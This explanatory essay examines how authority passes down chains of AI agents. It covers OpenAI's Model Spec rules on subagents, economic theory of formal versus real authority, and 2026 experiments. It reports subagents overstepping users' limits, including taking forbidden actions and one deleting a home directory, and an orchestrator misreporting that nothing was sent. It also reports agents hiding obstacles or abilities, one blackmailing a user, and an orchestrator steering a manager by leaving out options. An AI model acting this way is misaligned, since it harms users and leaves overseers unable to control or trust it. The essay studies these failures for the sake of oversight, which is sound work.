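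OpenAI (2025) set out a hierarchy of instructions in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version, although OpenAI had reworded much of the document.

| Level of authority | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
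| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds | Root rules |
| Developer | Customers who build software on OpenAI's models | Root and system instructions |
| User | People who use that software | Root, system and developer instructions |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults | Any higher instruction, even an implied one |
| None | The model's own messages, tool results, quoted text | Not applicable: the model treats them as information unless a higher instruction gives them authority |

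OpenAI also sets some defaults at the developer and user levels, which developers or users can explicitly override. If two messages at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

In the hospital example, OpenAI controls the root and system levels, the software company that built the storage tool is the developer, and the manager is the user. The software company's instructions outrank the manager's, even though the hospital owns the files, because OpenAI ranks people by their role in the conversation. If the hospital had built its own tool, it would be both developer and user.

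The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the system level, developers and users, subject to its root rules. This works much like residual control, since OpenAI lists what it reserves and leaves the rest to others. None of the remaining power goes to the model, which acts on someone else's behalf even when it fills gaps in its instructions. A root rule forbids the model to pursue goals that don't follow from those instructions, such as avoiding shutdown or accumulating resources.

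This power is only lent to developers and users too, because OpenAI can change the root rules. Its *Model Release Notes* list four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, before the one in October. OpenAI also does not expect the text to settle everything. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares it to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs people to interpret it.

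### The rules about subagents

The October 2025 version has a root rule on scope, meaning the recorded limits on what an agent may do, spend and access. A scope covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. It must also include a time limit, after which the model does nothing more until someone confirms a new scope. Only the original user or developer can approve a change, even if exceeding the scope would seem to be in the user's interest.

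Under the same rule, a model may not create subagents unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises it. OpenAI lists creating subagents as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and self-modification. A model that delegates must ensure that its subagents, and their subagents, work within the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop.

The authorisation can be very broad. OpenAI offers developers two sample instructions for its multi-agent feature. One forbids subagents unless the user explicitly asks for them, and the other invites the model to use them whenever they would materially improve speed or quality. With the second, the manager might never learn that subagents were used. By default, only three subagents can be active at once, but there is no fixed limit on how many a single run can create.

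"The same scope" is also a loose standard. It lets every subagent have all of the orchestrator's permissions, and it relies on the orchestrator to pass on the limits accurately. Technical controls can impose narrower limits without relying on the orchestrator.

Mowshowitz found that, in the newest version, OpenAI now tells models not to get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. OpenAI has also moved the rule on controlling side effects, which favours reversible actions and few surprises, from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this move, but reports an assessment from Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do. The change could matter in a chain if a subagent treats its orchestrator as the user.

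OpenAI says the Spec is a target that its models don't yet fully meet. Its public compliance tests cover text-only interactions. For now, OpenAI measures behaviour in agentic settings internally, so outsiders can't use the public tests to see how well subagents follow these rules.

### When an orchestrator's output becomes an instruction

In the October 2025 version, messages written by the model, which OpenAI calls assistant messages, have no authority. An orchestrator is a model, so its messages would seem to have no authority either, but a subagent that gave them no weight would have nothing to do.

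An agent's authority over another agent depends partly on how software labels its messages. Every message in a conversation has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The application assigns the role, and the model can't change it. If a developer places an orchestrator's text in a new conversation as a user message, the subagent will give it a user's authority. The same text would rank higher as a developer message, and would have no authority by default as a tool result. A programmer's choice of label can therefore determine whether the subagent treats "delete the scans" as an order or as information.

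OpenAI's definitions allow for one AI agent to direct another. The user role covers what people type, but it is also a catch-all for other data that developers want the model to have. OpenAI also notes that a model running behind a developer's application cannot detect whether there is a separate human user.

None of the five roles is for another agent. OpenAI's multi-agent feature does track which agent produced what, using names that show each agent's place in the tree. The root agent is /root, a reviewer it creates might be /root/reviewer, and the reviewer's subagent might be /root/reviewer/tester. The name identifies the sender, but doesn't establish what the sender may order or whether the human would agree.

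The Spec's treatment of tool results suggests a better answer. A higher-level instruction can give authority to text that otherwise has none, even implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally wants it to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI tells models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state its assumptions.

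If developers applied this approach to chains of agents, a subagent would treat the orchestrator's message as evidence of what the human wants and follow it only as far as the human's request plausibly covers it. But the subagent would need to know the request to judge that, and many subagents start without it.

### An order beyond the human's limits

Suppose the manager has told the orchestrator that agents may compress and move files but not delete them, and the orchestrator orders the subagent to delete the scans anyway.

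Under Hart and Moore's rule, the manager's ban on deleting the scans stands, because the manager is the most senior party with an idea about them. Baker and colleagues would also let the manager overrule the orchestrator, but that doesn't help once the scans are gone. The orchestrator had no right to order the deletion, because the manager had not allowed it, but Simon's theory explains how the order could still succeed, since the subagent may accept orders to delete files.

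By OpenAI's rules, the orchestrator is clearly at fault. It has exceeded its scope, failed to hold the subagent to the same scope and used delegation to get round a restriction. The rules are less clear about what the subagent should do. If it can see the ban and recognises it as the manager's, it should refuse. But if the application has labelled both messages as coming from the user, the rule that later messages override earlier ones would favour the orchestrator's instruction.

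If the subagent can't see the ban, nothing in its conversation conflicts with the order. It could still notice that patient scans don't belong on a volume labelled non-clinical and suspect a mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, and the recommended response is to offer to archive them instead. An orchestrator could prevent such an offer by writing "delete permanently and don't ask". If that arrived as a user message, the subagent might take it as permission to set aside the rule on side effects. OpenAI makes the orchestrator responsible for passing on the human's limits, which doesn't help when the orchestrator ignores them.

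### An approval the subagent cannot check

Suppose instead that deletion needs the manager's approval, and the orchestrator reports that the manager has given it. The orchestrator may have misread a message, accepted a forged one or made up the approval.

In the economic models, nobody has to wonder whether someone senior has really given an order or approval. Simon's employer gives orders directly, the boss in Baker and colleagues' model accepts or rejects each project in person, and Hart and Moore's ranking works as designed. But Baker and colleagues' premise implies that the right to approve stays with the boss, so a report of an approval can't replace the approval itself.

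OpenAI's rule on scope leads to the same conclusion, because only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. The orchestrator's claim that approval was given is not enough. When the origin of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ask for confirmation before any action that could have serious consequences. But a subagent that can write only to other agents will probably ask the orchestrator and receive the same claim again.

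A developer could fix this with a separate tool. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature, any agent in the tree can call a developer-defined function, which the developer's application runs. One such function could send the manager the question and return the answer without involving the orchestrator. The developer would also have to tell the agents to accept these answers as approval, because tool results have no authority by default.

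If deleting the scans saves 100 and a wrongful deletion costs 50,000, relying on a reported approval is worthwhile only if fewer than about one in 500 such reports is false. Checking may therefore be justified even though it takes time and most reported approvals may well be genuine. While the subagent waits for confirmation, it could move the scans to cheaper storage if its scope allows that. OpenAI's rules don't specify how much proof of an approval a subagent needs.

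### A task withdrawn midway

Now suppose the manager cancels the whole project after an hour, while subagents are still moving files.

All three theories allow the manager to stop the work. In Hart and Moore's model, the manager now has an idea about the files, so no one below gets to decide what to do with them. For Simon, an order to stop is one that a worker would normally accept. Baker and colleagues add that a boss who overrules people too often gets less effort from them later. The subagents won't react that way, but the employees who set up the project might.

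Under OpenAI's rules, the manager's new instruction replaces the old one, and the orchestrator must make sure every subagent obeys it. Because this duty is in a root rule, a developer's instruction to finish every job probably couldn't cancel it. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the newest version of the rules adds a section on human oversight that says models should stay correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. If the new instruction never reaches a subagent, the time limit on that subagent's scope should eventually stop it.

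How fast the order takes effect depends on the software. In OpenAI's feature, the orchestrator would need to interrupt the active agents, because a message would only join a queue. An interrupted agent keeps its context, so another agent could still restart it with more work. If the tool that moves files is one of the developer's own functions, the developer's application can stop the moves more reliably by no longer carrying out the calls.

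An immediate stop could leave half of the scans on the old volume and half on the new one. OpenAI wants models to plan for interruptions before they take irreversible steps, for example by making backups and recording how to undo their changes. It is unclear whether a subagent may move the scans back after the order to stop. Doing so might spare the clinicians some trouble, but the subagent's authority to move files ended when the manager withdrew the task. To avoid this uncertainty, the manager would have to specify whether "stop" means leaving the scans where they are or moving them back first.

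## Formal authority and real authority

The manager has the right to decide about the scans throughout, but someone else may still make the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call this right formal authority, and they call effective control over a decision real authority. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever knows enough to choose has real authority.

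### Who learns what, and who decides

A principal and a subordinate can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which all look alike at first. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the subordinate some private benefit, such as useful experience or an easier job. Some projects would be so bad that neither party would choose a project at random.

The model has four steps:

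1. The principal decides who will have formal authority.
2. Both parties investigate. Each learns either everything about the payoffs or nothing, and a better chance of learning takes more effort.
3. The party without formal authority reports as much of what they have learned as they like.
4. The party with formal authority picks a project, or none.

Suppose the principal keeps formal authority. If the principal has learned the payoffs, they pick their own favourite project, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate has learned them, the subordinate recommends their own favourite and the principal approves it, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. Refusing would earn the principal nothing, and picking a different project at random could be disastrous. The subordinate's favourite is worth something to the principal on average, because their interests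 overlap at least a little.

The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where

- B is the profit from the principal's favourite project;
- E is the probability that the principal learns the payoffs;
- e is the probability that the subordinate learns them;
- α is congruence, the share of B that the principal gets on average from the subordinate's favourite project (in the simplest case, the probability that both have the same favourite);
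- g(E) is the cost of the effort the principal needs to reach E.

The principal gets EB from the cases it understands and (1 − E)eαB from approving the subordinate's proposals in the others. If B is 100, E is 20%, e is 60% and α is 0.9, these amounts are 20 and 43.2. The total is 63.2 before the cost of effort, and more than two thirds of it comes from decisions the subordinate really made.

Approving everything makes sense only if the subordinate's preferred project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if the subordinate might prefer a project that loses the principal money, the principal can withhold approval until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules this out. Deleting the scans could be far worse than leaving them alone, so a manager who knows nothing about them has good reason to demand such evidence rather than approve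 by default.

### Initiative and control

A subordinate's knowledge affects the decision only when the principal lacks it, so the more the principal investigates, the less the subordinate gains from investigating. Aghion and Tirole use the term "initiative" for the subordinate's effort to find and suggest good projects. Their main result is that a principal increases the subordinate's initiative by giving up control.

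Suppose the subordinate's chance of learning the payoffs equals the principal's chance of not learning them. With B at 100 and α at 0.9, a principal who never investigates gets 90, because the subordinate always learns the payoffs. A principal who learns them half the time gets 50 from their own choices and 22.5 from the subordinate's, or 72.5 in total, even before subtracting the effort of investigating.

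This principal would like to promise not to interfere, but the subordinate knows that an informed principal will overrule them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the principal may do better by staying uninformed, since this makes the promise credible. The principal can also hand over formal authority. Aghion and Tirole expect this when a decision matters little to the principal, when it matters a lot to the subordinate, or when the principal trusts the subordinate to make it. Principals should keep decisions in areas they already know well, where they need less initiative from others.

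In an intermediate arrangement, the subordinate starts work without approval, and the principal can stop it later with some loss. The principal then intervenes only when letting the work continue would cause a larger loss. A manager who lets subagents act and reads the log afterwards has this arrangement. It works when subagents move files, because someone can move them back, but it gives subagents complete control over permanent deletions.

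### What moves real authority downwards

A superior can lose real authority without giving up any rights, most obviously through overload. A manager who has an hour for checking and needs three minutes to understand each decision can understand 20. That is 5% of the decisions if the agents make 400, and 0.5% if they make 4,000. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

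Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a firm. A superior with too many subordinates can't interfere much, so the subordinates show more initiative. In their model, the best team is always so large that adding one more subordinate would lose money if nobody changed their behaviour. This is a reason to overload a manager of people, but it applies to AI agents only if they also work harder when they are supervised less.

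Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole model a product that will soon become obsolete, so each day the superior spends checking is a day of lost sales. The shorter the product's life, the less the superior checks, and if congruence is high enough, the superior approves the proposal without checking. An orchestrator waiting for approval may hold up several subagents, which puts the same pressure on the person who approves its plans.

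Having many superiors can also weaken control. If four hospital departments share the savings from the storage project equally, each gets a quarter of the benefit of checking but does all the work of its own checks. Each then has a reason to leave checking to the others, although in some versions of the model the extra checkers make up for this. The departments may also want different things. If each has a veto, they may block the subordinate more often, but under looser rules the subordinate may be able to exploit their disagreements.

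Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. Software can log every approval and refusal, but a 99% approval rate could mean that a manager has excellent agents or that the manager isn't reading their proposals.

### A chain with two layers of agents

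Aghion and Tirole leave hierarchies with more layers to future research. The following example, which extends their model to a manager, an orchestrator and a subagent, uses invented numbers and is not from their paper.

Suppose the manager understands 5% of the decisions, the orchestrator 60% and the subagent 90%, and that the most senior party who understands a decision makes it. The manager then decides 5% of cases. The orchestrator decides 60% of the remaining 95%, or 57%. The subagent decides 90% of the remaining 38%, or 34.2%. In the last 3.8% of cases, nobody understands the decision and nothing happens.

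Suppose also that congruence is 0.9 between the manager and the orchestrator and 0.9 between the orchestrator and the subagent, which multiplies to 0.81 between the manager and the subagent. The manager gets the full payoff from their own decisions, 90% of it from the orchestrator's and 81% from the subagent's. The total is 0.05 + 0.57 × 0.9 + 0.342 × 0.81, or about 84% of the best possible payoff before effort costs.

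Each of the other rows in the table changes one number.

| Case | Manager decides | Orchestrator decides | Subagent decides | Nobody decides | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5% | 57% | 34.2% | 3.8% | 84% |
| Manager understands 20% | 20% | 48% | 28.8% | 3.2% | 87% |
| Orchestrator understands 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 77% | 8.6% | 76% |

The manager has formal authority over every decision in all three rows, but makes at most a fifth of them. Making the manager four times as well informed raises the payoff by less than three percentage points, because the agents' choices already yielded most of the best payoff. With these numbers, congruence matters much more. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.7 at each step, the manager's payoff would fall from 84% to 62%.

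The calculation assumes that each party's chance of understanding a decision is independent of the others', but some decisions are probably hard for everyone. If the orchestrator understood every decision the manager did, and the subagent every decision the orchestrator did, nobody would understand 10% of them, and the payoff would fall to about 79%. The calculation also assumes that nothing happens in that 10%, which is optimistic because language models can make a proposal about almost anything.

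Multiplying the congruence figures assumes that disagreements at the two steps are unrelated. An orchestrator and a subagent that run on the same model might agree almost all the time. The subagent's congruence with the manager would then be close to 0.9, and the payoff would rise to about 87%. But the orchestrator would catch few of the subagent's mistakes, because both would tend to miss the same things.

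The average also treats every decision as equally important. Even with a payoff of 84%, the harm from one bad decision, such as deleting the scans, could outweigh the benefit of all the good ones.

### Which assumptions suit software

The principal's side of the model fits human supervisors of AI agents well, because checking still takes a person time and effort. Learning the payoffs is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. With B at 100 and α at 0.9, that is 46 if the subordinate learns the payoffs 60% of the time (e = 0.6) and 19 if the subordinate learns them 90% of the time. If α and e are both 0.99, it is about 2. As agents improve, people have less reason to check them, and real authority moves to the agents without anyone deciding that it should.

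Research on people who work with AI supports the same conclusion. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person may rationally accept an AI system's answer even when their own would be more accurate. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100, the person would be right 95% of the time and the AI 90%, and the effort of working out the answer reduces the person's payoff by 10. Accepting the AI's answer gives 90 on average, while working it out gives 85. *Delegation and Verification under AI* also finds that people can rationally delegate too much and check too little, without psychological bias.

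Paying people to check does not easily solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models workers who can either make an effort or submit an AI assistant's output unchanged. If their pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting any given effort from them grows without limit as the AI becomes more accurate. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, find that an organisation that wants effort from a human may give that person the decision even though the AI's choice would be closer to the organisation's preferences, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. The trade-off between initiative and control therefore still applies to the people in the chain.

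It applies much less to AI agents, which put in the same effort whether or not someone may overrule them. Suppose the subagent in the earlier example learns the payoffs 90% of the time whatever the principal does. A principal who never investigates then gets 81 on average, and one who learns the payoffs half the time gets 90.5. Because the subagent's effort no longer falls, checking always helps the principal, leaving aside the effort of checking.

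Because pay doesn't motivate software agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies monitoring and built-in limits as the remaining ways to control them. Giving an agent more freedom saves the principal some reviewing but increases the losses from decisions the principal would not have made.

It is less clear whether agents have anything like private benefits. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but this may change as agents start to act for many different people and organisations. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that some agents have already pursued a goal at their user's expense, by blackmail or by hiding their abilities. An agent that hides its abilities looks a lot like a worker who avoids effort.

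The model still works without private benefits, since congruence can be below 1 just because the subagent has misunderstood what the manager wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains why such misunderstandings may be more common with AI. Employees learn an organisation's plans and values from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. For an AI agent, someone has to spell out those reasons beforehand, in a form the agent can use and the principal can later inspect.

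If agents do have aims of their own, people also have to worry about what the agents tell them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may start with information that would make the principal's investigation easier. The subordinate benefits from sharing it only if they expect to gain more from the principal's favourite project than from having the decision themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the same consideration would presumably affect how much a strategic AI system shared with a human. An agent without aims of its own has no motive to withhold information, but it may still leave out something important.

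### An experiment on reviewing AI work

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers check the same work less carefully when they believe an "AI employee" produced it. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. The respondents came from the United States, Canada and the European Union, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*. Of the respondents, 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational chart or a similar chart of who does what.

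About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly told each manager that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3, or from a human employee called Alex. Both employees supposedly reported to the manager.

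Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes, but it did make a difference among those whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Requested another review when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
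| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The figures for "AI employee" add the estimated effect of the label to the average for "AI tool". The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reviewer misses errors or flags things that are not errors. It was 16% lower for "AI employee" than for "AI tool". Most reports of the study give this figure, though BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says managers found 18% fewer errors. Calling the author a human employee did not cause a similar drop, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

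In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said these managers were "kicking it down the road" by asking someone else to check. But some of the requests may have been sound decisions under the experiment's rules. Managers earned tickets for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets for requesting one if they had caught more. Managers in the "AI employee" group caught fewer errors, so requesting a review was more often the right choice for them. Their decisions about whether to request one matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often.

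Wiles and colleagues connect their results to Aghion and Tirole's model. The managers kept formal authority because they gave final approval, but the label may have moved real authority to whoever produced the draft. In the model, a principal checks less because the subordinate seems more reliable or because the principal has less at stake. The managers did not become more confident about signing off the documents, which is some evidence against the first explanation. In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggests that managers did not think finding an AI employee's mistakes was their responsibility, which fits the second explanation.

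The evidence for the effect of the label is fairly weak. If 23% of the 813 managers also had AI agents on their charts, only about 60 of them saw each label. The researchers could not randomise which organisations had such charts, so something else about these organisations might explain the pattern, although frequent AI use, company size and working in the technology industry did not produce the same one. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the main outcomes, but the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers had planned to examine this subgroup.

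The low rate of error detection is more striking than the effect of the label. Managers who were told that the drafts came from an AI tool caught an average of only 41% of the errors, so most errors remained after a manager's approval, even though the label made managers in the subgroup more careful. The managers were working under time pressure, but so are many people who approve AI work.

### Control through the choice of options

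The managers in that experiment could read the whole document, but a manager who supervises an orchestrator may see only the options it reports. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even when a manager signs off on the choice.

Suppose the subagent finds that deleting the scans would save 100 and moving them to cheaper storage would save 70. The orchestrator tells the manager only about deleting the scans or leaving them where they are. The manager investigates both options and puts the expected harm from deletion at 60. Deletion is then worth 40 and leaving the scans is worth nothing, so the manager approves the deletion. Everything the orchestrator said was true and the manager chose freely, but the orchestrator had already ruled out the best option by not mentioning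 cheaper storage, which would have been worth 70.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority chooses what to reveal and can therefore report selectively. But a principal who learns anything learns about every project, so an omission can't mislead an informed principal. Real managers can understand every option they see and know nothing about one that was left out. In the two-layer calculation, the 5% of decisions that the manager understands could include some in which the orchestrator has already made the most important choice by leaving out an option. A subagent can do the same to the orchestrator by reporting only some of the options it found.

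*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. In the scans example, that evidence would have to include the option of cheaper storage.

The company that trained the model also influences which options people see. Park calls this stacked delegation, because an organisation delegates judgement to an AI system with limits that a vendor has already set and the organisation can't change.

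Park tested how firmly four models held to their recommendations in 20 business dilemmas. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and must either halt production or continue while monitoring the contamination. Park first asked for a recommendation without pressure, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. The table counts only dilemmas in which the model, before the pressure was added, usually favoured the option that fitted its vendor's likely values, such as halting production.

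| Model | How often pressure reversed the usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before instruction and alignment training | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after that training | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% |

Comparing the two versions of Llama, Meta's openly available model, shows that training after the initial stage can make recommendations much harder to change. This later training also changed whose interests the model put first. When Park asked it to rank five groups affected by a business decision, the share of rankings with shareholders first fell from 69% before the training to 28% after, while the share with customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

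These are small models that newer ones have overtaken, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. Park also gave the models both options in each dilemma, so the experiment tests how they choose between options, not which options they would show a manager. The claim about control through choosing which options to show therefore still rests on theory. Many people would want a model to keep recommending that the food company halt production, so a firm recommendation isn't necessarily a fault. But a hospital that relies on such a model has let the vendor decide how firmly the model sticks to its recommendations.

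## What agents do when instructions run out

In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory. A subagent deleted most of the user's home directory instead. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. The case resembles that of the hospital's unopened scans. A single incident can't show how often subagents overstep, or why, but several experiments from 2026 give a better idea.

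### Whether limits survive delegation

Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks in eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law. In each, the user asks for preparatory work and rules out certain actions until they have approved that work. Agents may check a batch of payments, for example, but not issue them. The agents have tools for the prohibited actions as well as the permitted ones, so they can always overstep. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it.

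The researchers gave the tasks to a single agent, to networks of peers that could pass work to one another, and to hierarchies in which supervisors split the work among the agents below them. They tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) and ran each combination of task, structure and model once. The table gives averages over the five models.

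| Structure | Number of agents | Tasks with all required steps finished | Tasks with a reserved action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks | 2 to 8 | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Hierarchies of agents finished more of the work but broke the user's limits far more often. The number of agents doesn't explain the violations, because networks of eight peers broke those limits in fewer than 1% of tasks.

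Hierarchies overstepped more partly because they made more tool calls. A three-level hierarchy made about 69 per task, compared with about six for a single agent. But going by the paper's counts, the share of calls that were reserved actions also rose, from about 0.07% for a single agent to 0.5% with one level of supervisors and 1.1% with three.

Xu and colleagues blame the handoffs, because a worker at the bottom of a hierarchy knows the user's limits only from what the supervisors above it have written. They had a separate model check whether each message still contained the limit. When a limit disappeared, it was usually at the first handoff. Even in three-level hierarchies, 72% of the losses happened at that point, compared with the roughly one third expected if every rewriting were equally risky.

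In one test, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted the agents to prepare the record for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The top supervisor correctly passed this condition to two supervisors below it. One of them forwarded an empty message. Its two workers worked out the task but not the condition, and each sent the record to the school. The workers under the other supervisor received the condition, stopped at a draft and asked the user. The top supervisor then reported that nothing had been sent. The records were fictional, but a real clinic that received this report would have had no reason to look for the mistake.

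Lost limits explain only some of the violations. Three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the judging model found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. In nearly a third of tasks, agents overstepped even though the limit had apparently survived every handoff. Three-level hierarchies of GPT-5.6 Sol lost the limit in about half of tasks but overstepped in only 1%, so their workers mostly held back even without the user's warning.

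The prompts may have contributed. Xu and colleagues told workers to finish their part from end to end with every relevant tool, and told supervisors to call any tool that was still useful before writing the final answer. Different wording might produce different rates. But the prompts also told supervisors to include a heading for the user's limits in every instruction, so the supervisors that dropped those limits did so despite a reminder.

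The worst results came from a mixed team, with GPT-5.6 Sol at the top and the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano everywhere below. Averaged over the hierarchies, this team overstepped in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. Its orchestrator often failed to pass on the limit, and its workers didn't restrain themselves. Developers have a good reason to build such teams, since cheaper workers reduce costs, but testing each model separately would not reveal the problem.

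These rates may not hold for newer models. Both OpenAI models ran with their reasoning turned off, and newer releases have overtaken all five models. Based on the published counts, GPT-5.6 Sol appears to have run about 200 tasks per structure, not the 600 the paper reports, so its low rates are based on only a few violations.

A subagent usually receives both a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the developer, and the orchestrator's message. It is less clear which prevails when they conflict. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a system of personal agents, explains that a subagent interprets the orchestrator's request in light of its assigned persona, but does not test what happens when the two conflict. Xu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. In one version of their two-level hierarchy, each worker had a role. One was a compliance officer, whose system prompt told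 it to check the work against the task's limits and object to anything that overstepped them, though it could not block anything. This made little difference: agents took a reserved action in 12.6% of tasks with the roles and 11.7% without them.

### Asking, guessing and stopping

A subagent that never receives the human's limit has to guess it, ask about it or stop. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these agents do. It used 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the background information or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. Two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-5.6 models and GLM-5.3 ran in four harnesses, which are the software that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls. Each model attempted every complete and incomplete version three times in each harness, for a total of 20,160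 runs.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal usually fails to finish, so the human finds out that something was missing. But agents finish as often without knowing the limits as they do with complete instructions, so the human gets the result they asked for and may not know that the agent broke a rule to produce it.

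The 4.7% figure measures how often agents avoided breaking a limit that nobody had told them about. The agents could not have known the hidden rules, and the researchers had deliberately put forbidden tools within reach, so the figure is not evidence of disobedience. Arbel and Hoffman's models did much better at guessing hidden contract terms, but most of those terms followed convention, whereas a rule about which files an agent may open can be specific to one organisation.

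The agents could ask for clarification but seldom did. Across the incomplete versions, they asked in about 9% to 11% of runs with three of the harnesses and 27% with the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, so a developer who picks the harness also partly decides whether the human hears about gaps.

The published estimates imply that agents also asked much more often when the goal was missing (roughly 30% of runs) than when the limits were missing (about 4%). This is understandable, since an agent can't easily start work without a goal but can without limits.

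Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results under complete instructions. The share of runs that finished the task within the limits rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the original instructions omitted the goal, but only from zero to 3.2% when they omitted the limits. A manager who promises to answer every question will therefore prevent few violations of unstated limits, and would prevent many more by stating the limits at the start.

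In all of these runs, one agent worked directly for a user. A subagent might ask more often if its orchestrator answers quickly, or less often if its instructions are to finish its part without interruption.

Earlier research found the same reluctance to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises two such tests. In one, ten language models asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In the other, agents tended to invent missing details for a tool call. Telling a model to ask doesn't necessarily help. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models told to ask either did so for every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They got better results by training a small model to judge when to ask and what to ask. Their tests involved answering questions, not carrying out tasks with tools, so they are weaker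 evidence about agents.

### Obstacles that nobody reports

Sometimes an agent has clear instructions but cannot follow them. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

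If an agent doesn't report an obstacle that its instructions don't cover, the human can't decide how to handle it. Suppose the manager tells the agents to check old files against a list of patients still in treatment before deleting anything, and the subagent can't find the list. Someone has to decide whether to look for another list, skip the check or leave the files alone. If the subagent skips the check and reports only that it has removed the unused files, it has made that decision for the manager, who would probably have chosen differently but doesn't know a decision was needed.

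Delegation makes such omissions harder to catch because the manager sees only the orchestrator's summary of its subagents' reports. The manager also can't rely on error signals. *MAESTRO* (2026) tested multi-agent systems and found that runs that go wrong often finish without a clear one.

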